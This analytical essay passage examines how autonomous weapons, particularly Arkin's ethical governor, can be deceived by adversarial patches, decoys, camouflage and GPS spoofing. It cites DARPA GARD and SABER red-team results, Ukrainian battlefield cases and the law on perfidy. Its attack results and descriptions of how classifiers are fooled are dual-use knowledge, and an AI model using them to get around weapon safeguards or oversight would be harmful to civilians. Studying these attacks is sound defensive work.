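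DARPA's main programme on adversarial examples was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* says the programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, since existing ones worked only against particular attacks. By March 2024 the programme was ending and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). At the event the article covered, DARPA official Matt Turek said that a sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. He was describing a possibility, though people sometimes repeat it as an experimental result.

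GARD's public test platform, Armory, does have results. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, software looked for objects in 20 overhead pictures from a driving simulator. The attacker knew the detector and placed a patch in the scene:

| Measure | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Real objects missed | 29% | 80% |
| False detections per picture | 3.1 | 56.1 |
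| Real objects given the wrong class | 3% | 1% |

The false detections matter most for a governor, because they show that a patch can create objects as well as hide them. A robot ordered to attack a class of target might detect dozens that don't exist. But that many would probably alert an operator, and the patch almost never made the detector mistake one real object for another. When the detector also had a depth sensor, which the attacking software could manipulate too, precision still fell from 0.66 to 0.14. A simple defence raised it to 0.16.

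Another test is closer to Turek's school bus, because the attacker chose the false label in advance. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports that the strongest attack succeeded in 99 of 100 tests, with or without a basic defence. Attacks did less damage to software that follows moving objects. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the software's overall score fell from 0.55 to 0.32, mostly because it lost sight of objects and only slightly because it confused one with another. All these results are baselines that GARD's researchers set out to beat, so they do not show how good the programme's best defences were.

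DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks the Pentagon's own AI systems under realistic conditions. Researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, where they had full control of the data and access to the software. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. He planned to test ground vehicles before drones.

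These machines carry more than one kind of sensor. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicles and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drones, and tells the attackers to consider all of them. Kitware, an American software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop the physical attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that BAE Systems received $3.9 million for methods and tools to assess the systems.

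In January 2026 DARPA still stated on its *SABER* page that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and called the risks to AI on the battlefield "largely unknown". This is the fairest description of the experimental evidence, but it is not reassuring. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, argues that good results under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active.

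### Decoys and disguised aircraft in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys on a large scale since 2022. The Washington Post reported in August of that year that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. Ukrainian officials said the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. An American diplomat indirectly supported their account by remarking that Russia claimed to have destroyed more launchers than the United States had sent, but the number ten remains Ukraine's claim. If it is right, the copies fooled people rather than machines, because Russian drone crews spotted them and passed the coordinates to ships, which fired missiles at those coordinates.

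The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones Russia was then flying at Ukraine were unarmed decoys, under a plan that Russia called Operation False Target. On radar they resembled armed Shahed drones, so Ukrainian crews had to use ammunition on them or risk letting an armed one through. The use of these decoys is well established, since many have crashed and people have examined the wreckage, but nobody outside the two armies can say how much ammunition Ukraine wasted on them. The sensors correctly detected flying objects, but the crews, and any software that helped them, could not tell what the objects carried.

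The best-known possible case of deceiving a recognition program is the car tyres that satellite pictures showed on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers in 2023. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She gave no figures, and Russia has not explained the tyres.

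In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with small drones that it had smuggled close to them in lorries. Its videos show tyres laid on top of some of the aircraft it struck. Ukrainian accounts describe human operators who steered by video, with software to take over if the connection failed. The tyres did not save those aircraft from human pilots, but the attack does not show whether they would have confused the software alone.

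### False positions and lost signals

The clearest evidence that an enemy can defeat machines in combat concerns satellite navigation. The Excalibur artillery shell uses GPS to steer itself to coordinates. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told the US Congress in 2024 that it hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6 per cent after six weeks of Russian countermeasures. The Washington Post saw confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the later figure below 10 per cent. Ukraine had little reason to invent a failure in a weapon it wanted, so these figures are more credible than most from the war.

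The shells failed mainly because of jamming, which drowns out a signal. Airline crews have confirmed that spoofing, which sends a false signal, works too. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, counted about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 in August, many of them near war zones. Some aircraft showed positions far from their real ones, and false locations set off terrain warnings at cruising altitude. The governor's kill-zone check is also vulnerable to false positions.

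Ukraine says that it also spoofs Russian drones with false navigation signals. On one night in November 2024, its air force reported 188 drones, lost track of about half and saw five fly towards Belarus. Those five are good evidence of spoofing, because Belarus is allied to Russia. The drones that disappeared are weaker evidence, because unarmed decoys also crash when they run out of fuel.

### Drones that recognise targets

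Jamming also cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gave both armies a reason to put recognition software on board. Kateryna Bondar described the Ukrainian systems in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Usually, a pilot marks a target on the screen and the software follows it for the last stretch. She reported that this raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not come from a controlled test, but a large gain is plausible because a jammed drone without such software usually misses.

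If a pilot marks a dummy in this arrangement, the error is his, and the software follows the dummy. The software can also err by drifting from the marked vehicle to something beside it. Arkin's design differs from both cases because its software also has to decide what kind of thing the target is.

Some drones may already search for and select targets by themselves. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an examination of a Russian drone, the V2U, and said that it could do this. If so, it is an autonomous weapon. The captured hardware included a powerful processor of American design, but examining a processor is not enough to tell how often the drone picks the right target. When a drone of this type hits a dummy or a bus, it is rarely clear from the wreck whether a person or the software chose the target, and neither army publishes its mistakes.

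## Are human soldiers harder to deceive?

Arkin used human soldiers as the standard for his robots, and enemies deceive soldiers too. His assumption of honest perception counts against the design only if deception would cause robots to do more harm than it causes soldiers to.

Whether human soldiers are harder to deceive depends partly on which soldiers they are. A sentry at a checkpoint can see a stranger's face and shout a question at him. The drone in Arkin's simulations would replace a crew that watches a screen from far away. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 defence of such weapons, the international law professor Heller points out that a bomber crew never sees the people it kills, and that drone video leaves out much of the behaviour that shows what someone intends. He objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, who sees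 accurately and masters his fear, instead of with real ones.

### What people do with good evidence

In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin gives the USS *Vincennes* as an example of people misreading good evidence. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's own systems correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending. Heller cites a study that blames the captain's early guess that the aircraft was hostile. The crew had thought more than once that it might be civilian.

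Although nobody was trying to deceive the *Vincennes*, a deceiver looks for beliefs that survive contrary evidence, and Heller gives more recent examples of them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a particular make and model of car, and its operators discounted signs that they were watching something else, such as unexpected movements of people around the compound. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of people. By one account that Heller repeats, they had mistaken the building for a Taliban base, and a distinctive arch like one on a known base nearby strengthened their belief, even though such arches are common in the region.

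Probability theory shows what went wrong with the arch. A careful observer updates a belief by the rule

new odds = old odds × L,

where L is how many times more often the evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false. If hospitals have such arches about as often as Taliban bases do, L is about 1 and the arch should change nothing.

If two pieces of evidence are independent, the rule multiplies by both values of L, so their order doesn't affect the result, though it does affect people's judgments. In experiments with operators of the Patriot air-defence system, aircraft made some moves that suggested a friend and others that suggested an enemy. The operators relied more on a misleading clue when it came early, so an enemy who knew this could show the false clue first. Arkin expected to combine sources by some probabilistic method, and a program that used the rule above would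 not have this weakness. It would still need the right values of L, which change when an enemy starts building decoys.

Heller also draws on experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. The man's race did not affect how well they told guns from other objects, but they required less certainty before shooting a Black man. In the governor's terms, prejudice lowered τ but did not change λ. A robot's τ stays where someone set it, although its recognition software can learn prejudices from its training pictures.

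This is strong evidence for Arkin's general view of soldiers, but most of it concerns people who misread genuine evidence. A robot that reads evidence impartially will read a consistent set of false clues the same way.

Heller's point about patience bears more directly on deception. Someone who feigns surrender must eventually reach for his weapon. Heller argues that a robot could recognise that movement as well as a soldier could, and would probably wait longer for it because it has no instinct for self-preservation. Waiting works less well against a decoy such as a canvas tank, which doesn't have to move for the deception to succeed. The robot also needs a reason to wait, and Arkin's design gives it none when it has mislabelled a target with high confidence.

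### Petrov and the five missiles

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, two British researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence, argued the opposite in 2021, saying that people understand social situations in a way no weapon does. A person who sees armed men carrying a coffin can ask whether it is a real funeral. If software has a rule to spare funeral processions, soldiers can disguise themselves as one. If it spares children and recognises them by height, fighters can walk on their knees. A programmer has to foresee every trick, and there is no limit to the number of possible tricks.

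The Sharkeys concede that disguises may fool people too. A sham funeral with real mourners might deceive both a sentry and a robot. The fighters on their knees better support the Sharkeys' case, because almost any person would find the sight absurd. The same is true of the Marines who fooled DARPA's robot by hiding under a cardboard box.

The Sharkeys' other main argument is that machines respond to signals people cannot sense, such as very high sounds or small dots that look meaningless. This does add ways to deceive a machine, but they also say that a weapon's sensors might see through camouflage designed for human eyes. Replacing people with machines therefore removes some opportunities for deception and creates others. Which change is larger depends on the sensors and on how much the enemy knows about them.

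Their example of human intuition is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The computer reported one launch and then four more, and by Petrov's later account it gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

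Petrov's warning system showed him the equivalent of a very high λ, but he disbelieved it because the attack it reported made no sense. Arkin's governor has no step for rejecting a high λ on those grounds. It checks whether attacking an enemy convoy would be lawful, but not whether an enemy would plausibly park a convoy in the open beside a hospital.

Petrov was right when his instruments were wrong, but his case is weak evidence about people in general. It is one decision by one man, who later admitted that he had not been sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on. The *Vincennes* is also a single case, in which the crew was wrong even though the instruments were right. No enemy had arranged the false picture in either case, so neither shows how well people resist deception.

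### Heller on uniforms, toy guns and false surrender

Critics often say that a soldier must read a person's intentions before deciding whether he is a lawful target. Heller replies that under the law the answer usually depends on something visible. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A man who raises his hands has surrendered until he does something hostile, even if the soldiers facing him suspect a trick. Heller thinks telling such people apart mostly means recognising objects and movements, and machines are getting better at that.

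To show how good they already are, he cites a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do, and a security product that recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. These figures are weak evidence of how well such programs resist deception. The people who photographed the consumer goods, for example, wanted buyers to recognise them. Heller's legal point also makes deception easier in one respect, because appearance is easier to fake than intention. If a uniform is enough to make someone a target, an enemy can draw fire by putting one on a dummy.

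Arkin sees "no obvious way to compare" how well humans and machines recognise perfidy, and no reason to expect a significant difference. As evidence that people are bad at recognising it, he cites its survival over centuries. A fighter who feigns surrender usually has to put down his weapon in front of the enemy, and nobody would take that risk if soldiers generally saw through it. But this shows only that the trick works often enough to tempt someone. A desperate fighter might accept a one-in-ten chance, so we can't infer from its survival whether it fools soldiers 10 per cent of the time or 90.

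Heller makes his clearest concession about a case invented by Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, he expects a machine to do at least as well as the soldier. If they look real and the mother shouts nothing to show that they are toys, he concedes that a person would understand better that the children are playing. He adds that this is true of a calm soldier, but that one who has not slept for a day and a half and has just seen a friend die may fire anyway.

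Heller accepts the Sharkeys' claim about social understanding in principle but doubts how often real soldiers can use it. A study he cites supports this doubt. In its test, anxious police officers shot at surrendering suspects almost one time in five, nearly twice as often as calm officers. Drone crews, who work far from the fighting, are less afraid but also see less.

### Hacking an intact machine, or deceiving it

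Soldiers have one apparent advantage unrelated to perception, since they have no software that someone could rewrite. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, Klincewicz (2015) bases an argument against autonomous weapons on this point and directs it at Arkin's governor.

He begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a computer to consider what is relevant and ignore the rest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room containing a bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to set irrelevant facts aside,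 is still listing them when its bomb explodes.

A weapon that judges the consequences of an attack has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Klincewicz thinks any program able to handle it would be enormously complex. Complex programs have more bugs, and an intruder can exploit some of them to control the machine. A weapon therefore becomes easier to hack as it gets better at ethical judgement.

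Hacking in this sense changes what the software does. A hacker who got into the governor might delete the prohibition on attacking hospitals, lower τ or insert the assertion that a bus is a discriminated target. Someone who deceives the governor changes the scene instead, and the software works as designed. Engineers can keep hackers out by cutting a weapon's radio links or repairing the bug they used, but neither measure would help the governor tell a dummy tank from a real one. A false navigation signal counts as deception even though it arrives by radio, because the receiver is working properly when it accepts the signal.

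Klincewicz considers sealing the weapon off from hackers but argues that it would then suit only stable, predictable places, such as deserts or the open sea. A sealed weapon would also be hard to recall if someone noticed that it had been deceived, so sealing it can make deception more harmful.

His argument has gaps. Bugs do become more common as programs grow, but we can't infer from their number how many an enemy can find and reach. The militants in Iraq he mentions recorded video from American drones but gained no control over them. He also assumes that hacked weapons would do more harm than disobedient soldiers, and says in a note that this needs a more rigorous defence than he gives. Soldiers have a similar weakness, since an enemy can bribe them, threaten their families or send them false orders.

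For the charge against Arkin, hacking is a separate matter. Perfect computer security would leave his assumption of honest perception just as exposed.

### Sparrow's objection to the standard

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that Arkin chose the wrong comparison. In a 2016 article, he agreed that Arkin had shown how badly real soldiers behave, but denied that their behavior sets the standard for a weapon. An army that carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. We expect soldiers not to kill civilians deliberately or negligently because they are free not to, even though they often fall short. In Sparrow's view, comparing how many people each option kills is enough only for someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters.

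For a similar reason, he rejects an appeal to the wishes of local people. Civilians caught in a war may prefer a robot to a frightened and badly trained army, but their consent means little when those are the only choices.

His argument applies better to cruelty and carelessness than to deception. We can reasonably demand perfect intentions from a soldier, but not perfect perception. If he takes proper care and still fires at a skilfully made decoy, we could not have expected him to avoid the mistake. Since a soldier and a robot can both be honestly mistaken, it makes sense to ask which is wrong less often, and Arkin's comparison seems fair in such cases.

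Sparrow also has an objection that doesn't depend on error rates. Following Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war a person must treat an enemy as a human being, and that most people see sending a robot to kill someone as a failure to do so. If he is right, using the weapon would be wrong even if nobody could deceive it, so this objection doesn't help us judge how much deception matters. He is closer to Arkin on reliability, allowing that against ships, tanks and aircraft in a confined area, a robot might tell lawful targets from unlawful ones better than people can.

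### People and classifiers before the same pictures

Showing soldiers and recognition software the same decoys could settle part of this question. There seems to be no published test that does this with real military equipment and an enemy free to adapt. The nearest recent work uses everyday objects.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, partly covered 80 pictures of animals, devices and other things with horizontal stripes. The stripes were black, or took their colour from the object or from the scene around it. People saw a striped picture for 150 milliseconds, then a second picture without stripes, and had to say whether both showed the same kind of thing. The 165 participants in the final results were right this often:

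| Stripes | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 457 ms |
| Black | 87.4% | 485 ms |
| Colour of the object | 87.1% | 487 ms |
| Colour of the scene | 85.5% | 491 ms |

Stripes in the colour of the scene, which work most like camouflage, lowered people's scores the most, though only by about two points more than black stripes did. Older convolutional image classifiers, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, instead did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. Most of the transformers tested, a newer type of classifier that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, followed the human pattern, but only slightly.

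These results don't show whether people or machines did better overall. The classifiers had to choose one of 1,000 labels, whereas people answered a yes-or-no question that they could get right half the time by guessing. The researchers also excluded participants who scored below 75 per cent. The experiment does suggest that the covering that most confuses people may not be the one that most confuses a given classifier. An army may therefore have to consider both human observers and classifiers when it designs camouflage.

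*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) reports that when software missed a camouflaged object, people also found it hard to see, but when the software reported an object in an empty background, people easily recognised the mistake. This finding comes from examples of failure, not a test of deliberate deception. The difference between misses and false alarms matters for a governor because false alarms lead to wrongful attacks. A person who checked each proposed target might catch many false alarms, but would catch fewer when the false target was a decoy built to convince people, like the wooden rocket launchers that Ukraine says fooled Russian drone crews.

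### When every robot makes the same mistake

Even if a robot and a soldier were equally easy to deceive, a thousand robots might not be equivalent to a thousand soldiers. Suppose that ten human crews and ten identical robots each meet the same type of decoy, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of attacking it. Both groups make five mistakes on average. If the crews judge independently, the chance that all ten attack is

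(1/2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.1%.

If the robots always respond alike, the chance that all ten attack is 50 per cent.

Real groups fall between these extremes. For n observers who each err with probability p, let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the number of mistakes is then

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·r].

In the example, the variance in the number of mistakes is 2.5 when the correlation between errors, r, is 0, and 25 when r is 1. The typical spread around the average is therefore about 1.6 mistakes for independent crews and 5 for identical robots. Soldiers' errors are correlated too, because they hear the same briefings and, as Heller notes, groups under stress tend to suppress doubts. With r at 0.2, the crews' spread would be about 2.6 mistakes. The robots' r should be below 1 because they rarely see a decoy from exactly the same angle or in the same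 light, but their shared software keeps it high.

Correlation raises the average number of mistakes when the enemy can experiment, but not by itself. Suppose he builds five designs, each with an even chance of fooling the robots. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 97 per cent, and he can then use that design against all of them. Against the independent crews, the best of five designs might fool seven out of ten in the trial. If that result was only luck, the design would fool five out of ten on average the next time.

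Identical software also has an advantage. Once engineers understand a trick, they can correct every robot with one update, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers and then train their replacements. But the update can also spread a new mistake to every robot at once.

### Speed, and the chance to stop

The harm from a successful trick depends on how long it goes undiscovered:

wrongful attacks = attacks per hour × share aimed at false targets × hours until discovery.

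Suppose four crewed aircraft each attack once an hour, and half their targets are false. If someone discovers the trick after two hours, the crews will have made four wrongful attacks. Forty robots that each carry six weapons and attack three times an hour would use all their weapons in that time and make 120 wrongful attacks. Both are deceived at the same rate, but the robots make more wrongful attacks because there are more of them and they attack more often.

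A commander could avoid this by using few robots and making them wait, in line with Arkin's argument about patience. But the military reasons for wanting such weapons favor using many robots and having them act fast. Arkin's own list in the UNODA chapter starts with "force multiplication", meaning fewer soldiers can do a given job, and he quotes a prediction that future weapons will be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct.

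The Sharkeys argue that at such speeds a person who notices a mistake will notice it too late. Petrov could act on his doubt because the Soviet procedure put a person between the warning and the response. Arkin's governor lets an operator stop an attack by pressing a button, but the operator needs a working radio link and enough time to press it. Arkin wants robots to be autonomous partly so that they can keep working when an enemy jams communications, but the same jamming would stop the button from working.

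A soldier who walks up to a burning tank and finds a decoy made of canvas and wood can decide on his own to hold his fire at the next one, and can warn others. Bomber and missile crews seldom get that close, and may learn of a mistake no sooner than a robot's owners would. Even people with the time and authority to stop an attack may not do so. Some people aboard the *Vincennes* had considered that the aircraft might be civilian, and the operators in the Kabul strike were watching the compound beforehand, but both attacks went ahead.

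## Who is at fault when a weapon is deceived, and what must be tested beforehand?

If an enemy makes a column of buses look like a military convoy and a robot with Arkin's governor bombs it, a defender of the governor could answer that it applied the law correctly to what it perceived, and that the enemy is at fault. The strength of this defence depends on which deceptions the law forbids and what it requires of an attacker who faces them.

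Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also forbids perfidy and requires precautions in attack, but states disagree about the details.

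### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. Its examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The article permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

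A heated canvas tank that draws a robot's missile is therefore a lawful ruse, however convincing it is, because the enemy is not feigning legally protected status. A printed pattern that hides an army lorry from a classifier is lawful for the same reason. The enemy has not cheated in either case, so the robot's operators cannot defend themselves by blaming enemy cheating.

Two fighters could pretend to surrender by raising their hands in front of a robot equipped with the governor. The robot would hold its fire and call friendly forces to take them prisoner, and the fighters would shoot the soldiers when they arrived. This would be perfidy under any interpretation, because the soldiers would have come because they trusted the surrender, even though the false signal reached a machine first.

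Perfidy violates Article 37 only if it leads to someone's death, injury or capture. The article's wording doesn't seem to cover the two fighters if they feign surrender only to get close enough to smash the robot, since they harm no person. It probably doesn't cover a tank crew that imitates the heat of a bus only to escape attack either, though the case for perfidy is much stronger if the crew uses the disguise to approach and kill. A red cross on an ammunition lorry is unlawful even if nobody is hurt, because Article 38 separately forbids misuse of the emblem.

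Whoever disguised the buses in the opening example feigned military status, the reverse of what Article 37 describes. A court could still hold him responsible for the deaths, on the view that he used his enemy's robot to attack the passengers. The defence is strongest here, but even if he is guilty, the robot's owners may not have taken enough care.

### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

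The diplomats who wrote Article 37 had human adversaries in mind. The article concerns "the confidence of an adversary" and acts that lead "him" to believe something about the law. A classifier that labels a man "surrendering" has no such beliefs, so it is unclear whether deceiving the classifier alone can be perfidy.

Lawyers have already disagreed about this over computer attacks. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law of cyber operations by an international group of experts, imagines an attacker who kills an enemy commander through his pacemaker. The attacker's software uses false credentials to make a computer network accept it as coming from a legitimate medical source. Most of the experts thought betraying the computer system's confidence was enough for perfidy. The others thought only a human being can have confidence, so manipulating a machine without affecting anybody's perception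 is not perfidy. The manual does not bind states, and no international court appears to have decided the point.

An argument that Heller makes for another purpose supports the majority. He argues that autonomous weapons decide nothing, since they carry out targeting rules that people wrote, in reply to critics who object that a machine should not decide to kill. In his view, when such a weapon kills, the people who chose what kinds of target it attacks have decided to kill. By the same reasoning, when a robot spares a man with raised hands, the people who wrote its rules have decided to spare him, and he betrays their confidence if he then attacks.

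The ban's purpose also supports applying it to deception of robots. If fighters may feign surrender to robots, armies will have a reason to program robots to ignore surrender, and people who really want to give up will die. But courts are supposed to read criminal prohibitions narrowly, and the minority's reading is closer to the ban's wording.

Heller's argument makes it harder to blame the deceiver alone. If the people behind the robot made the decision to kill, they are also responsible for how carefully they made it.

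### What an attacker still has to do

An enemy's crime does not cancel the attacker's duties towards civilians. Article 51 explicitly requires a side that faces human shields to still take precautions, which Article 57 sets out. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible at the time, given military and other circumstances, so an attacker can comply with Article 57 and still misidentify a target.

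The governor's search for a weapon and release point is a serious attempt to meet the second of these duties. The governor does much less about verification, since it requires no closer look once λ reaches τ. If the enemy is known to use decoys and the drone has time for a closer look, an attacker who skips that look has not done everything feasible.

Article 50 of the Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, when it is doubtful whether they are serving the enemy's military action. The Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but a 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information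 indicates that they are military objectives.

Neither article gives a number, so lawyers cannot derive τ from them. Both also apply only when somebody has a doubt, and a good decoy that produces a high λ leaves the robot with none. If only the robot's own doubt counted in law, a skilful deceiver would remove the presumption by removing the doubt, so what the people in charge ought to have known matters a great deal.

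### What a reasonable commander should have known

Courts judge commanders on the information available to them at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of Finnmark, in northern Norway, in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The troops did not come, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge. It found that the danger as it appeared to him could justify his decision, even if he was wrong.

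The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the standard more fully in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available. A commander can therefore fail by not finding out what he could have or by misusing what he knew.

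Suppose a robot attacks a decoy of a type not seen before and kills the driver of a nearby taxi. If the commander had no sign of decoys and the engineers had tested the classifier against plausible ones, this is an honest mistake. Now suppose intelligence officers had told the commander that there were hundreds of decoys in the area. λ is the same as before, but it is no longer a reasonable basis for the attack, because it doesn't take that intelligence into account. If the engineers had found in tests that the classifier mistakes such decoys for real targets, and nobody restricted its use, the commander and his superiors would have even less excuse.

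With an autonomous weapon, people also make much of this judgment earlier. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide, while the engineers who choose the training pictures and the officers who set τ have weeks or months and can consult the published experiments on deceived classifiers and the history of decoys in war. They can't be expected to predict every trick, and perhaps nobody would blame them for failing to foresee Marines hiding under a cardboard box, but they would have no excuse for failing to foresee that somebody would try to hide.

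A breach of these duties does not make anyone a criminal. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, which a deceived operator normally lacks. Heller thinks critics overstate the "accountability gaps" of autonomous weapons and that robots and soldiers hardly differ in this respect. He is probably right about honest mistakes, since a court would not usually convict a deceived soldier either. But the state can be responsible for inadequate precautions even when no individual is guilty.

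Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. On the usual reading, reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use, not every possible misuse. Decoys and camouflage are lawful and every competent army uses them, so encountering them is part of the expected use of any weapon that selects targets by appearance. A review of the governor based only on missions like Arkin's two, in which every label was correct, would leave out that part. Arkin built a prototype and never offered it for such a review. Article 36 doesn't prescribe tests, and states need not publish the results of their reviews.

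### Recognising surrender

Surrender is the hardest case, because the robot can do wrong either by trusting a signal or by distrusting it. Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) was the first long treatment of the problem by an ethicist. He starts from the reason for the convention of accepting surrender, which is that it saves lives on both sides, including those of winners who would otherwise have had to keep fighting. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as that person abstains from hostile acts and doesn't try to escape.

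Sparrow grants, for the sake of argument, that robots can tell military targets from civilian ones in some settings. He even suggests that a robot might find enemy soldiers by treating every human-sized heat signature as a soldier if there is a radar reflection typical of a firearm within half a metre of it. But that method only detects an armed person. To recognise surrender, the robot must also detect that the person has dropped the weapon, left cover and put up their hands.

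Sparrow expected this to stay difficult for perhaps several decades, for two reasons. The first was that computers perceive badly, which is less true now because recognition software has improved a great deal since 2015. The second was that signals of surrender depend on context. A soldier can raise his hands, but the crew of a tank or a ship has to show its intention in some other way. The robot must work out what people mean by their actions, and better cameras help less with that.

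People do surrender to machines. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone. The drone was unarmed, and human operators were watching its video.

A robot that accepts every apparent surrender is easy to exploit. Fighters can raise their hands whenever an armed drone appears and pick up their rifles when it leaves, since a drone can't take prisoners. (Sparrow mentions the ability to accept a surrender as a separate, neglected problem and leaves it aside.) The obvious remedy is to teach the robot to detect false surrenders, but an invented example shows the danger. Suppose that 10 of 200 apparent surrenders are false. A program detects 8 of the 10 and wrongly distrusts 10 per cent of the 190 genuine ones, or 19 people. If the robot fired whenever the program suspected a trick, it would shoot

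8 + 19 = 27

people, of whom 19, or 70 per cent, had really surrendered.

Article 41 rules this out, because suspicion alone does not end a person's protection. The robot therefore has to accept apparent surrenders and the risk that they are fake, which fits Arkin's view that robots should put civilian lives above their own survival. But the friendly forces that Arkin's governor summons share some of that risk, so they need to know that only a machine has judged the surrender.

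Sparrow examines four solutions to the problem and argues that none is likely to succeed entirely. An army could require a human controller to approve each attack, but an enemy can block this by jamming the radio link. A second option is to limit the robot to certain targets or munitions, and a third is to limit it to certain domains, such as undersea warfare. Finally, the army could issue "surrender beacons", devices that signal surrender to robots. The robot would then not have to work out whether a crew was signalling surrender, but the crew could switch on a beacon and keep fighting.

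He also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash", by how much opportunity they have to act independently between release and impact. The distinction is useful for analyzing deception in general. When a missile hits a target that an officer chose a minute earlier, the enemy has had little time to surrender or replace the target with a decoy. A drone that searches for hours gives them many more chances to do either, and the officer's original judgment covers less of what happens.

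### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The best-known official rules on testing such weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which appeared three years after Arkin's book. It required testing to ensure that autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Its definition of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan had left this threat out of their 2009 paper.

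The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), goes further:

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works against adaptive adversaries | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it works against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Deception of AI | No separate rule | Designers must make AI resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing |
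| New enemy countermeasures | No express trigger for a new senior review | A new senior review if expected countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval |
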